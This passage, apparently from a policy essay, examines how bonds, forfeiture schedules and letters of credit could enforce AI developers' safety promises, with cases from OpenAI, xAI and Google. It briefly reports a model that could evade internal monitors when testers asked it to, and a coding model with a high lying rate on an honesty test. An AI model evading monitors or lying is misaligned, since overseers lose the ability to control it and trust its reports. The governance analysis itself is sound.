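The finding of September 1 was also open to question, but from the other direction. The main evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) is that Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. It also used two unknown flaws in a separate test of attacks on V8, a component of web browsers. A developer with $2 billion at stake could argue that this evidence, though alarming, falls short of "many" critical systems. OpenAI had no such sum at stake and interpreted the definition to its own disadvantage.

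The release decision required a broader judgment about whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI found that they did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra respected security limits better than its predecessor but could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try. Reasonable experts could disagree about whether such a model was ready for release, and the framework sets no numerical threshold that would resolve the disagreement.

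### The rewritten framework that hasn't appeared

When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, it said it expected to update the document again before any model reached Critical. On August 18, 2026, the company was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), although Astra may already have reached that level. OpenAI said the new version would bring its safeguards together across training and deployment.

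By early December, no rewritten version appeared to be public. OpenAI's announcement that Astra was Critical still linked to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which introduced the April 2025 text. *Managing frontier AI risk*, a blog post OpenAI published in November, described the company's current safeguards. The latest published framework therefore still has the disputed table, the duty to halt and no list of safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI did not break a promise by releasing Astra before the rewritten version, because it had only said what it expected to do. For the same reason, an obligee would be unwise to accept the word "expect" in a bond.

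In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework for the purposes of SB 53. This document repeats the definition of Critical cyber ability almost word for word, under the name Tier 3, but doesn't require OpenAI to halt development at that tier. It also doesn't tie misalignment safeguards to a particular level of cyber ability. OpenAI instead commits to tailor its precautions "as appropriate" and not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

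OpenAI still describes the older framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. But the document it wrote for regulators omits the two clauses that caused the most trouble in 2026. A bond that referred only to "the developer's safety framework" would invite a dispute over which document it meant.

### A number that didn't settle the matter

Both OpenAI disputes involve ambiguous wording, a problem that a numerical limit might avoid. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, adopted such a limit in August 2025. According to Gallagher, the company committed not to deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%.

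Nobody seems to have disputed the score. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. This argument has some merit, since a programmer who wants a bug fixed may not care how the model behaves in a test for lying. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding models often do.

xAI decided the question itself. If its commitment was as broad as Gallagher's summary, with no exception for coding models, a neutral adjudicator could have ruled against the company in an afternoon. The redrafted cyber promise would have prevented the argument by covering "any model" above its limit, whatever the model was for.

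Numerical limits can cause smaller problems too. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with what Gallagher calls an "honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold". That figure is below a limit on lying only if it measures how often the model lied, not how often it was honest. A bond would have to specify which rate it uses. When a score is one point under the limit, it also matters who ran the test and how many times.

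Gallagher describes a similar dispute over scope at Google. The company's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had also done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on a new model. Outsiders could only guess at this from a test score and a release date, but an adjudicator with access to Google's records could easily have checked it.

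### Sixteen companies and their public records

The largest attempt by outsiders to judge compliance has the same limitation. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments that the White House began collecting in 2023. The commitments didn't specify what would count as keeping them, so Wang and colleagues broke them into 30 yes-or-no questions based on excerpts from the text. For example, they turned a commitment on societal risks into four questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. They looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

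The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

These figures would make a poor trigger for a bond. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public document showing that the company had kept its promise, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything about their models. A company with excellent security might sensibly keep the details secret, and would then lose its bond despite having met its commitment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may well have met commitments without saying so. Meanwhile, a company that published a good policy and ignored it would keep its bond.

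A low score can mean that a company broke its commitments, published little evidence, signed late or had little to which the commitments applied. The first companies to sign, in July 2023, made commitments that covered only models more powerful than any then available, and some later signatories largely don't develop models. Apple signed in July 2024, so it had only about five months to publish evidence before the cutoff.

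The study shows that outsiders can turn vague promises into specific questions, though the scorers sometimes disagreed, and they refined their criteria as they went. Such changes are sensible in research, but a developer with a bond at stake would be entitled to see the final questions before signing.

### Drafting faults in common

The easiest fault to fix is the undefined conjunction in the GPT-5.3-Codex case. OpenAI could settle its meaning by adding either "whether or not the model has long-range autonomy" or "if the model has long-range autonomy" to the safeguards column. The second version would also need a rule for models whose autonomy can't be tested well. The redrafted cyber promise treats a model without a valid score as covered, and the same default would work here. A model would count as autonomous until a named test showed otherwise, which would have given OpenAI a strong reason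 to build the test before releasing the model.

Developers also have too much freedom to decide what their promises cover. xAI and Google decided this after the fact. OpenAI's framework assigns the final decision in advance to an internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, for cases where it is unclear whether a model is covered. Some exceptions are reasonable, and perhaps coding models should be exempt from a test of honesty. But a developer should have to list its exceptions when it signs the bond, or ask the adjudicator for a new one before releasing the model.

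Self-assessment is harder to fix with better wording. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, and can reject the group's recommendations or decide without it. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decisions, but the board may reverse them. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before, while OpenAI maintained that the team still existed. Outsiders can hardly judge how independent a company's assessors are when they can't agree on whether those assessors still have a team.

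OpenAI did declare Astra Critical, even though doing so hurt the company considerably, so self-assessment doesn't always favor the developer. But a bond would give a developer more to lose by answering honestly. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its core commitment to pause development. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the company's safety policy, said the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. That pressure existed without any bond. In November, OpenAI invited four outside organizations to examine its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring, as it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their findings could be valuable evidence, but under the published framework OpenAI's leadership still makes the decisions.

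The frameworks also set no deadline for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a finding that Astra was Critical. The start of that period is uncertain by a day, because the company's August 7 post dates its first conclusion to the night before, while its August 18 post dates it to August 7. A day can matter in a bond with a fixed term. If a $2 billion bond on Astra had expired on August 31, and its trigger had been continued work on a model that OpenAI had found to be Critical, the company would have got its money back the day before it announced the finding. The drafters could avoid this by giving an outside tester 14 days to decide once a model first scores above a set level, and by treating the model as Critical if the tester misses the deadline.

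## How much should be forfeited, and should the developer get time to put things right?

If any breach costs the developer the whole $2 billion, it loses as much for filing a safety report late as for giving away the weights of its most dangerous model. An adjudicator may be reluctant to order such a large forfeiture, and a developer that has already committed one breach has little reason to avoid another.

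### Why a bigger penalty can be harder to impose

Economic models of punishment used to treat the size of a fine and the chance of having to pay it as separate choices. They implied that a government might do best to check rarely and impose the maximum fine on everyone it caught. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, argued that the two are linked when courts must find guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A larger fine makes a wrongful conviction worse, so courts want more proof and convict less often. This is a reason to set penalties in proportion to the offence. A bond dispute would normally require less proof than a criminal trial, but an adjudicator deciding whether to take $2 billion from a company would probably feel some of the same reluctance.

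Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel (2014), in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, modeled the decision to punish as a trade-off between two mistakes: punishing an innocent party, which costs that party the fine, F, and letting a guilty party go, which leaves a wrong of size A unpunished. An adjudicator who gives equal weight to each dollar of either mistake should punish only if the probability of guilt is at least F / (F + A).

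If the adjudicator judges how serious a breach is by how much the developer gained from it, it would need to be 80% sure of the $500 million breach in the running example before ordering a $2 billion forfeiture. For a late report that saved the developer $5 million, the adjudicator would need to be about 99.8% sure before ordering the same forfeiture. If the forfeiture for the late report were only $20 million, 80% would be enough.

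Feess and colleagues also tested the idea on 192 people in a German laboratory. Each participant played both a judge and a potential thief, who could steal money meant for charity. The money might also vanish by chance, so a judge who saw it was gone couldn't be certain anyone had taken it. Raising the fine from the amount stolen to twice that amount made judges about 7.5 percentage points less likely to punish, but theft still fell by about 15 points on average.

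The effect of a larger fine depended on the quality of the evidence. When there was only a 10% chance that money would vanish without a theft, judges punished 44% of the time at both fines. When the chance was 50%, doubling the fine cut punishment from 45% to 20%, and the expected cost of stealing fell slightly. Theft fell in this case too, perhaps because the thieves noticed the larger fine but didn't foresee how lenient the judges would be. A developer with $2 billion at stake would hire lawyers to predict that leniency. A very large forfeiture therefore seems safer with a trigger that is easy to prove than with a phrase like "adequate safeguards".

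### A reason to stop

The economist George Stigler objected to uniform penalties for a different reason. If a thief will lose a hand for taking five dollars, Stigler (1974) observed in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, "he had just as well take $5,000". Penalties must rise with the seriousness of the offense to give people a reason not to commit a worse offense instead of a lesser one. Economists call this marginal deterrence.

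Suppose the developer accidentally misses a report deadline and expects to lose its whole bond. It can now run its new model without safeguards and gain $500 million with no further penalty. Under Stigler's rule, the expected penalty should grow at least as fast as the gain from going further. The expected penalty may grow somewhat even if the forfeiture stays the same, because enforcers look harder for people who commit larger offenses.

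Stigler also remarked that people rarely make enforceable promises to be "creative, noble, or steadfast in crisis", or enforce them only after a flagrant violation. A $2 billion bond on a vague promise to be safe might likewise be enforced only after a flagrant violation.

### When is a breach serious enough?

A materiality threshold could protect developers from trivial claims by setting how serious a breach must be before it triggers any forfeiture. There is a lot of experience with these thresholds in company mergers, where the contract often lets the buyer withdraw if the target suffers a "material adverse effect" before the deal closes.

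In April 2017 the German company Fresenius agreed to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for about $4.3 billion. Akorn's profits then collapsed. Whistleblowers wrote to Fresenius, whose investigators found that Akorn couldn't show that much of the data behind its products was reliable. Fresenius pulled out, and Akorn sued to force the sale through. The judge sided with Fresenius (Laster, 2018, *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG, et al*), and Delaware's Supreme Court affirmed the decision in December 2018. Delaware courts had never before let a buyer terminate a merger on this ground after a trial, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Akorn* (Micheletti and Atkins, 2018).

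To meet its heavy burden in such cases, the buyer must show damage to the target's long-term earning power, over a period "measured in years rather than months". In an earlier case, a 64% fall in a meat company's quarterly earnings wasn't enough, largely because the meat industry has well-known cycles. Akorn's decline, by contrast, had already lasted a year and had causes likely to persist. In the next such dispute, Channel Medsystems v. Boston Scientific, the same court found no material adverse effect, and the law firm Weil's *Just Because a Really Bad Thing Happens* concluded that the burden was as high as ever.

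The merger agreement defined a material adverse effect circularly, as something that has a material adverse effect. Laster treated the phrase as a substitute for a dollar figure, which leaves a court to set the threshold later. Akorn estimated that the data problems would cost $44 million, while Fresenius feared they could reduce Akorn's value by up to $1.9 billion. Laster settled on about $900 million, or 21% of Akorn's value. He relied mainly on "my own intuition and experience" to decide whether this was material, and checked his answer against benchmarks such as the 20% fall that defines a bear market. He warned readers not to treat 21% as a fixed threshold. The case involved a five-day trial and 1,892 exhibits, and the opinion ran to more than 220 pages.

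The test for a material adverse effect would be a poor fit for a safety bond. A developer could run a dangerous model for a week and, by luck, do no lasting damage to anyone's earnings, so a bond with this threshold might pay out only after a disaster.

A lower threshold in the same agreement is more useful. Akorn had promised to make reasonable efforts to run its business normally "in all material respects". Laster read this phrase as excluding trivial complaints but covering significant departures from what the buyer could expect. Akorn had broken the promise by, among other things, canceling regular audits and sending fabricated data to its regulator. A developer might similarly skip tests or mislead an outside tester, and an adjudicator could find that material even if nobody had been hurt.

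Laster also rejected Akorn's argument that Fresenius couldn't complain about a risk it had known of when it signed. The promise was meant to settle who would bear that risk. By the same reasoning, a developer shouldn't escape forfeiture by showing that the obligee always knew AI safeguards were unreliable.

Drafters shouldn't leave the word "material" undefined, though. Where a contract sets no threshold, American courts often consider five factors to decide whether a breach is material, and one is how much the breaching party stands to forfeit. An adjudicator who followed this approach could treat a large bond as a reason to excuse the developer, which is the same problem Andreoni raises. The parties can avoid this by setting their own threshold, such as a number of days that a covered model runs without a listed safeguard.

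### Time to put things right

A cure period gives the developer time to fix a breach before it forfeits anything. Akorn's agreement with Fresenius gave Akorn 30 days after a warning to begin good-faith repairs, but only if it could finish them by the deadline for closing the deal. Akorn argued that Fresenius had to wait as long as repairs were under way, though Akorn's own witnesses thought they would take about three years. Laster held that Fresenius could leave immediately, because a breach that Akorn couldn't cure by the deadline didn't qualify for extra time. A safety bond needs a similar fixed end date, or a developer could delay forfeiture for years by showing that it was still working on the problem.

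A developer can cure a late report by filing it. It can also install a missing safeguard, but that doesn't undo the risk it has already taken. It can't cure a release or theft of model weights, because it can't know that it has recovered every copy, and it can't cure harm that has already happened, so neither of these breaches should have a cure period.

Even for a missing safeguard, a free cure period lets a developer profit from a deliberate breach. Suppose the $500 million gain in the running example builds up evenly over 150 days, at about $3.3 million a day. A free 30 days would be worth $100 million. If the clock started only when the obligee gave notice, the developer would also keep whatever it had gained before then. It would be better to start the clock on the day the breach began and charge for each day.

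### Bonds that cost more when a company misses its target

Companies already accept modest automatic penalties in sustainability-linked bonds. The company borrows from investors as usual, but also promises to reach an environmental or social target by a set date. If an outside verifier finds that it missed the target, the interest rate goes up. The increase is typically 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points) and ranges from 20 to 50, according to ABN AMRO's *Sustainability-linked bond market at a crossroads*.

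The Italian energy company Enel issued the first of these bonds in 2019. It promised to cut the emissions from its power generation to 148 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in 2023. Emissions that year were 160 grams, down from 365 in 2017, and Enel blamed the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine for the miss. In April 2024 Enel told investors that it would pay an extra 25 basis points of interest on bonds worth €5.75 billion, and the miss also affected $4.75 billion of dollar bonds, according to Energy Connects' *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds*. TwentyFour Asset Management's *Small miss for Enel, big step for the sector* puts the total at about €83 million over the bonds' remaining life, which it considers too little to materially affect Enel's credit.

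Enel had a sympathetic excuse and missed by only 8%, but it paid anyway. Greece's Public Power Corporation had already missed a target at the end of 2022 on a €775 million bond with a 50-basis-point step-up (Euromoney, *An issuer missing its targets means that SLBs work*). More recently, Air France-KLM and the hotel chain Accor both disclosed misses that triggered payments (Sustainable Investor, *Missed targets show a debt market in transition*). These cases are fairly good evidence that companies will pay a preset forfeiture when the trigger is a number and the sum is tolerable. They are much weaker evidence about a $2 billion forfeiture, since Enel's extra interest was less than 1% of the amount it had borrowed through the affected bonds.

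Critics often complain about the size of these penalties, and also that the targets are too easy. *Pricing of sustainability-linked bonds* (Feldhutter, 2024) estimates the average chance of missing a target at between 14% and 39%, and concludes that companies choose easy targets. Godemer's *Sustainability-Linked Bonds Have Long Road to Drive Impact* describes the bonds as "riddled with exit clauses" and other terms that protect the companies. GlobalCapital's *SLBs are missing targets. Good* takes the string of misses as proof that the targets weren't so easy. But companies may have learned the wrong lesson from the misses, because IPE's *Sustainability-linked bond market looks for 2026 breakthrough* expects them to set more modest targets from now on.

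The bonds may still do some good. *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2024) found that companies that issue them go on to cut emissions about seven percentage points a year faster than companies that don't. That could be partly because companies that already plan to cut emissions are more willing to issue the bonds.

Each of these bonds also has Stigler's problem on a small scale. Once Enel knew it would miss its 148-gram target, its 2023 bonds gave it no further reason to prefer 160 grams to 200. A safety bond should have more than one step, so that the developer forfeits more for a larger breach.

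### A schedule for the $2 billion

The table sets out four grades of breach for the redrafted cyber promise, using invented gains and probabilities. The expected penalty is the forfeiture multiplied by q1 − q0, where q1 is a cheating developer's chance of forfeiting and q0 is an honest developer's. This difference is largest for a late report because a date is easy to prove and few people would bother to bargain over $20 million. For the two most serious grades, it is the same as for the redrafted promise.

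| Breach | Total gain | Forfeiture | q1 − q0 | Expected penalty | Extra gain over the row above | Extra expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late report: still missing 14 days after it was due | $5 million | $20 million | 0.6 | $12 million | $5 million | $12 million |
| Short lapse: running a covered model without a listed safeguard for up to 30 days | $100 million | $10 million a day, up to $300 million | 0.4 | $120 million | $95 million | $108 million |
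| Long lapse: the same for more than 30 days | $500 million | $1.7 billion | 0.313 | $532 million | $400 million | $412 million |
| Irreversible or hidden breach: releasing the weights, losing them during a lapse, or concealing a long lapse | $550 million | $2 billion | 0.313 | $626 million | $50 million | $94 million |

The last two columns show that, in every row, the developer would lose more than it gained by going one step further, so it always has a reason to stop. During a short lapse, each extra day earns it about $3.3 million and adds $4 million to its expected penalty. With a flat $2 billion forfeiture, by contrast, going from a late report to a long lapse would earn it $495 million and cost it nothing extra.

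The schedule also makes the adjudicator's job easier. Under the formula from Feess and colleagues, an adjudicator would need to be 75% to 80% sure to order any of the four forfeitures in full, rather than the 99.8% sure that a late report would require without the schedule.

Late retests need their own rule, because under the redrafted promise an honest developer could have forfeited its entire bond for a single late retest. The developer could instead have 14 days to complete the test. If the score was below 60%, the developer would forfeit nothing. If the score was 60% or more, or never arrived, every day since the deadline would count as part of a lapse, so a developer that expected a bad result would gain nothing by stalling.

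However, a $2 billion bond limits how far penalties can be graded. Deterring a $500 million long lapse alone takes a forfeiture of about $1.6 billion, which leaves little room for heavier penalties. If hiding a breach reduced the gap from 0.313 to below 0.275, even the full $2 billion wouldn't deter it. The developer would have to post a larger bond, or the parties would have to make breaches harder to hide.

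### Owning up, doing it again and topping up

A discount for self-reporting could help with hidden breaches, but it's surprisingly hard to set. A developer that keeps quiet about a long lapse expects to lose about $617 million, because there is a 36% chance that it will forfeit $1.7 billion. If it confesses, nobody has to prove the breach, and only a waiver or a court can prevent forfeiture, which leaves a 63% chance of forfeiture with the probabilities used so far. A 40% discount would bring the expected loss from confessing to $643 million, which is still more than the loss from keeping quiet, so the discount would have to be larger. A 50% discount would bring it to $536 million, which is low enough to make the developer confess. But it would also make it profitable to break the promise and then confess, because the breach would bring in $500 million and add only $451 million to the $85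 million that an honest developer already expects to lose to false forfeiture.

Only a discount of about 42% to 45% avoids both problems, and no drafter could know the probabilities precisely enough to set it. A simpler solution is to offer a generous discount only for breaches that the developer reports within a week of when they begin. By then the developer would have gained at most about $23 million, so it would have little profit to protect.

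Many people would want a second breach to cost more than the first. One reason, given by Stigler, is that a first offense may be almost an accident, while repeated offenses are better evidence of a lasting tendency to offend. But Polinsky and Rubinfeld (1991), in *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders*, found that theory doesn't always favor escalation. Of the four cases in their model, the best second fine may be higher in one, may be lower in another, and stays the same in the other two. A modest rule might be enough here, such as also treating a third late report within a year as a one-day lapse, which would add $10 million to the usual $20 million.

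Refilling the bond is more important. After a long lapse, only $300 million would be left, and the expected penalty for another lapse would be at most $94 million. The developer should therefore have to restore the bond to the full $2 billion within, say, ten days. The threat of losing the last $300 million wouldn't persuade it to put in another $1.7 billion, so a developer that fails to refill the bond would need to lose something else as well, such as the contract or license it got for posting the bond.

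### Arguments over the grade

A schedule with four grades gives the parties more to argue about. Going from 30 days to 31 adds $1.4 billion to the forfeiture, so a developer would spend heavily on lawyers to argue that the model was idle on one of those days.

A single trigger also has a boundary, and the whole $2 billion depends on which side of it the developer's conduct falls. With a schedule, the developer might concede that it had broken the promise and dispute only the grade. The holder could then pay out the undisputed part at once. Grades can also be based on days and listed safeguards, which are easier to count than seriousness is to judge. The penalties don't have to rise smoothly either. *How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm* (Rasmusen, 1995) presents a model in which the best penalty sometimes jumps as the harm increases.

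An adjudicator who was uneasy about taking $1.7 billion for a long lapse might call it a short one and take $300 million. If that happened in more than about 7% of the cases that warranted the larger forfeiture, the schedule would no longer deter a long lapse. A drafter who copies a schedule from a field where the steps between penalties are small, such as sustainability-linked bonds, can easily overlook this problem. Having a milder option might also make the adjudicator readier to find a breach in the first place, which would let the schedule tolerate more of these lenient verdicts. But the limit would still be only about 20%, even if the adjudicator never overlooked a breach that the evidence and wording covered. The line between a short lapse and a long one therefore has to depend on something like access logs, which leave the adjudicator little room for leniency.

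## Can a bank pay on a document alone?

Access logs may leave an adjudicator little room for leniency, but someone still has to read them, and the developer can keep its $2 billion while it disputes them. A standby letter of credit allows payment to come before the dispute. In it, a bank promises to pay as soon as it receives certain documents, without looking into the facts. Outside the United States, banks more often call this a demand guarantee.

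### From application to reimbursement

The developer applies to a bank for a letter of credit. It agrees to repay whatever the bank pays out, and for $2 billion the bank will probably want collateral as well as a fee. The bank issues the letter to the obligee. The letter states the maximum amount, the expiry date and the documents a demand must include. If the obligee believes the developer has broken its promise, it sends the bank a demand with those documents. The bank checks them against the letter and either pays or explains what is wrong with them. Once it has paid, it collects the money from the developer.

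The parties usually adopt a set of standard banking rules. UCP 600 mainly covers letters of credit that pay for goods, and gives the bank up to five banking days to examine the documents. ISP98 covers standby letters of credit, and treats three business days as reasonable and more than seven as too long. URDG 758 covers demand guarantees. It allows five business days and normally requires the obligee to state how the other side broke the contract.

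Those rules apply only if the parties choose them, but Article 5 of the US Uniform Commercial Code is law in every state. Under the text in Trans-Lex's *U.C.C* (1995), a bank has a reasonable time to respond, up to seven business days. According to the official comment, which the D.C. Council publishes with its version of the law, a typical standby should take less than seven days because it involves few documents.

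Under the independence principle, the bank's duty to pay on a letter of credit doesn't depend on the contract between the developer and the obligee, so the bank can't refuse just because the developer says it kept its promise. Under the principle of strict compliance, the bank should pay only if the documents appear on their face to match the terms of the letter of credit.

Strict compliance leaves some room for common sense. According to the official comment, a document addressed to "Jeneral Motors" would still comply if nothing else was wrong with it. But small differences can matter a lot. In *Equitable Trust Company of New York v. Dawson Partners, Ltd* (Court of Appeal, 1926), a buyer asked for a certificate of quality from "experts", but a code word in a cable left it unclear whether one expert would do. The bank paid on one expert's certificate, and the seller turned out to be a fraud.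 The House of Lords later held that the buyer didn't have to reimburse the bank.

A bank must also ignore any condition that it can't check from a document. If the $2 billion letter of credit required the bank to pay "if the developer runs a covered model without the listed safeguards", the bank would have to disregard that condition. According to the official comment, a condition this central could take the instrument outside Article 5. The drafters therefore have to make payment depend on a document stating that a breach has occurred.

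### Bristles, greenhouses and oil

Courts make an exception for fraud. In the New York Supreme Court's *Sztejn v J Henry Schroder Banking Corporation* (1941), a buyer alleged that a seller in India had filled fifty crates with cow hair and rubbish and obtained papers that described the contents as bristles. The bank presenting the papers for the seller asked the court to dismiss the case because the papers matched the letter of credit. The judge, who had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, refused. He reasoned that a bank must pay a seller who ships poor goods, but doesn't have to pay one who deliberately ships none of the goods ordered if it learns of the fraud in time.

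The Court of Appeal's decision in *Edward Owen Engineering Ltd v Barclays Bank International Ltd* (1978) shows how narrow the exception is. An English company had agreed to build greenhouses in Libya for a state customer at a price of about £502,000, and had arranged a guarantee for 10% of that price. Barclays promised to pay a Libyan bank "on demand without proof or conditions", and the Libyan bank gave a similar promise to the customer. The company pulled out because the customer never provided the confirmed letter of credit it owed, but the customer still called the guarantee.

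The judges were willing to assume that the customer was at fault. But that didn't amount to clear fraud of which Barclays had notice, so Barclays had to pay. The company then had to pursue the customer in Libya, where it said it had no practical remedy. Lord Denning called such guarantees "virtually promissory notes payable on demand" and said a wise supplier would allow for the risk when quoting a price.

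In the United States, Article 5 lets a court block payment if a required document is forged or materially fraudulent, or if payment would help the obligee commit a material fraud. The developer must show that it is more likely than not to prove this, and the court must protect the obligee from any loss the delay causes.

Gao and Buckley (2003), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Standard of Fraud Required*, describe an earlier American case involving an arrangement much like a safety bond. The tenant of a luxury Swiss hotel had arranged a standby that would pay on the landlord's own signed statement that rent was overdue. The tenant argued that the landlord had already ended the lease and really wanted a penalty. Pennsylvania's highest court refused to stop the payment, and suggested that it would intervene only if a demand had "absolutely no basis in fact". Gao and Buckley note that courts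 have tended to announce this strict test in cases where there was no fraud under any test, so it is less clear how they would treat a borderline case.

Recklessness can also count as fraud, at least in Singapore. In *Winson Oil Trading Pte Ltd v Oversea-Chinese Banking Corp Ltd* (2024), a trader had demanded payment for two cargoes of gasoil. The trial judge found that the cargoes it described had never been shipped, and that the trader at best didn't care whether its statements were true. The Singapore Court of Appeal held that such indifference is enough for fraud. The same test applies to letters of credit, performance bonds and demand guarantees, according to a case summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood (2024). An obligee that certified a breach without caring whether one had occurred could therefore lose its right to the money. But an obligee that studied the developer's logs,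 misread them and honestly believed its reading would not have committed fraud.

### When a call is merely unfair

Singapore's courts will also stop a call on a performance bond if it is unconscionable, which roughly means that the caller acted in bad faith. In the Court of Appeal case *BS Mount Sophia Pte Ltd v Join-Aim Pte Ltd* (2012), a builder had provided a bond worth 5% of the price of a condominium project. The project's architect certified that the work had finished late, on August 27, 2010. The owner later called about S$360,000 of the bond, 12 days after the builder took the dispute to arbitration.

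The owner had not complained of delay before the call, and someone in the architect's office had earlier proposed July 19 as the completion date. The court blocked the payment until the arbitration because the owner didn't seem to believe that the builder was responsible for the delay. It relied on the whole sequence of events and cautioned against treating any single email as decisive. It also stressed that the builder needed a strong case, and that a mistaken call could still be legitimate if the owner honestly believed there had been a breach.

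The court treats these bonds differently from letters of credit that pay for goods because a performance bond only secures a possible claim for damages. A delay in payment therefore does less harm to trade, while an abusive call could leave a builder too short of cash to fight the arbitration. The legal scholar Nelson Enonchong has objected that the exception is vague, makes a bond less like cash and draws courts into disputes that the parties had left to arbitrators. The court answered by setting a high threshold, which probably keeps most disputes out of court but doesn't make bad faith any easier to define.

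The parties can also opt out of the wider protection. In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *CKR Contract Services Pte Ltd v Asplenium Land Pte Ltd* (2015), a builder had agreed not to challenge a call on any ground except fraud, and the court enforced that clause. The drafters of a safety bond under Singapore law could therefore keep the wider protection, which would make sense if the obligee alone decides when to call the bond, or consider giving it up if somebody independent decides. The architect's part in the condominium dispute is a reason for caution, though, because an outside signature doesn't guarantee an honest call.

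### How often do the papers fail?

Banks often find fault with documents. Bankers and lawyers told Mann (2000), in *The Role of Letters of Credit in Payment Transactions*, that sellers don't ordinarily present documents that meet the letter of credit's requirements. He then checked 500 randomly selected transactions, according to Katz's *Informality as a Bilateral Assurance Mechanism*. Corre's *Reconciling the Old Theory and the New Evidence* reports that in an "overwhelming majority" of them, the seller's first set of documents did not entitle it to payment.

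Mann was puzzled that people would pay for a letter of credit and then ignore its conditions, which often left the seller's payment dependent on the buyer's willingness to waive defects in the documents. A buyer who wants the goods has a good reason to waive them, but a developer about to lose $2 billion does not. An obligee with a defective certificate would therefore have to correct it before the letter of credit expired.

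Mann's results probably overstate this danger because he studied sales of goods, which can require invoices, shipping papers and inspection reports from several companies. A safety bond could require only one certificate. If 5% of certificates still contained a fatal defect, the largest breach that the redrafted cyber promise deters would fall from $626 million to about $594 million. The parties could avoid most of that reduction by attaching the exact form of the certificate to the letter of credit, with blanks for dates and amounts.

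There don't seem to be comparable figures on unfair calls. They would be hard to collect, since the parties may settle or arbitrate privately, and someone would have to decide which calls were unfair. Reported cases show what courts will tolerate, but not how often obligees make unfair calls.

### How an escrow agent differs

An escrow agent holds the developer's money, while a bank that issues a letter of credit promises to pay from its own funds. The agent's duties are usually limited to following written instructions. It might release the money when both parties sign a request or when it receives a final court order. It has no power to decide who is right, and the contract usually protects it from liability if it follows the instructions in good faith.

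If the developer and the obligee make conflicting demands, the escrow agent will normally keep holding the money or hand it to a court to decide who should have it. The second option, called interpleader, protects the agent well but brings back the delay that the obligee wanted to avoid. An escrow that needs both parties' signatures also lets the developer block payment, at least until a court rules.

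The drafters can remove the veto by telling the agent to pay on a certificate from somebody else, even if the developer objects. The agent then does much the same job as a bank. But the independence principle that protects letters of credit doesn't automatically apply to an escrow, so the contract has to say clearly that the agent must ignore objections.

When the developer alleges fraud, Article 5 also allows a bank acting in good faith to either pay or refuse, with some exceptions for innocent third parties. If the bank refuses and there was no fraud, it is liable to the obligee. In *Sztejn*, the judge saw no hardship in letting the bank wait, partly because the bank didn't want to pay until the parties' rights were settled.

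### A certificate for the cyber promise

For the redrafted promise and its four grades of breach, a certificate for the bank could read:

1. We are the Certifier named in this letter of credit.
2. We have found that the developer committed a breach of the following grade: [late report / short lapse / long lapse / irreversible or hidden breach].
3. The breach began on [date] and consisted of [description].
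4. The amount due under the schedule is $[amount].
5. We sent the developer this finding and our reasons on [date], at least ten days before signing this certificate, and considered any reply.
6. [Signatures of two people on the attached list.]

The bank would check that the right people appear to have signed, that every blank contains an entry, and that the certificate arrived before the letter expired. It could count the ten days on a calendar and compare the amount with a table in the letter. But it wouldn't investigate whether the model was actually covered or whether the lapse lasted 31 days rather than 30. In a nearly identical case in the official comment, a standby requires different certificates for different defaults, and the bank doesn't have to work out which default has occurred.

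The letter should name the certifier rather than describe one. In the official comment's example, a letter requires an award from a "duly appointed arbitrator", and the bank doesn't have to find out whether the arbitrator was duly appointed. A phrase like "a qualified AI safety expert" would be just as useless to a bank. The letter should also name at least one successor that can sign if the certifier closes down.

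The letter of credit also has to last longer than the promise. If both ended on August 31, a breach on August 30 would leave no time for the ten days' notice. Ninety extra days might be enough. If the credit expires too soon, the obligee may threaten to demand payment unless the developer extends it, as the owner did through its architect in the condominium case. The Singapore court thought that threat was improper, although such demands are common enough that URDG 758 has a procedure for them.

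### Who should sign?

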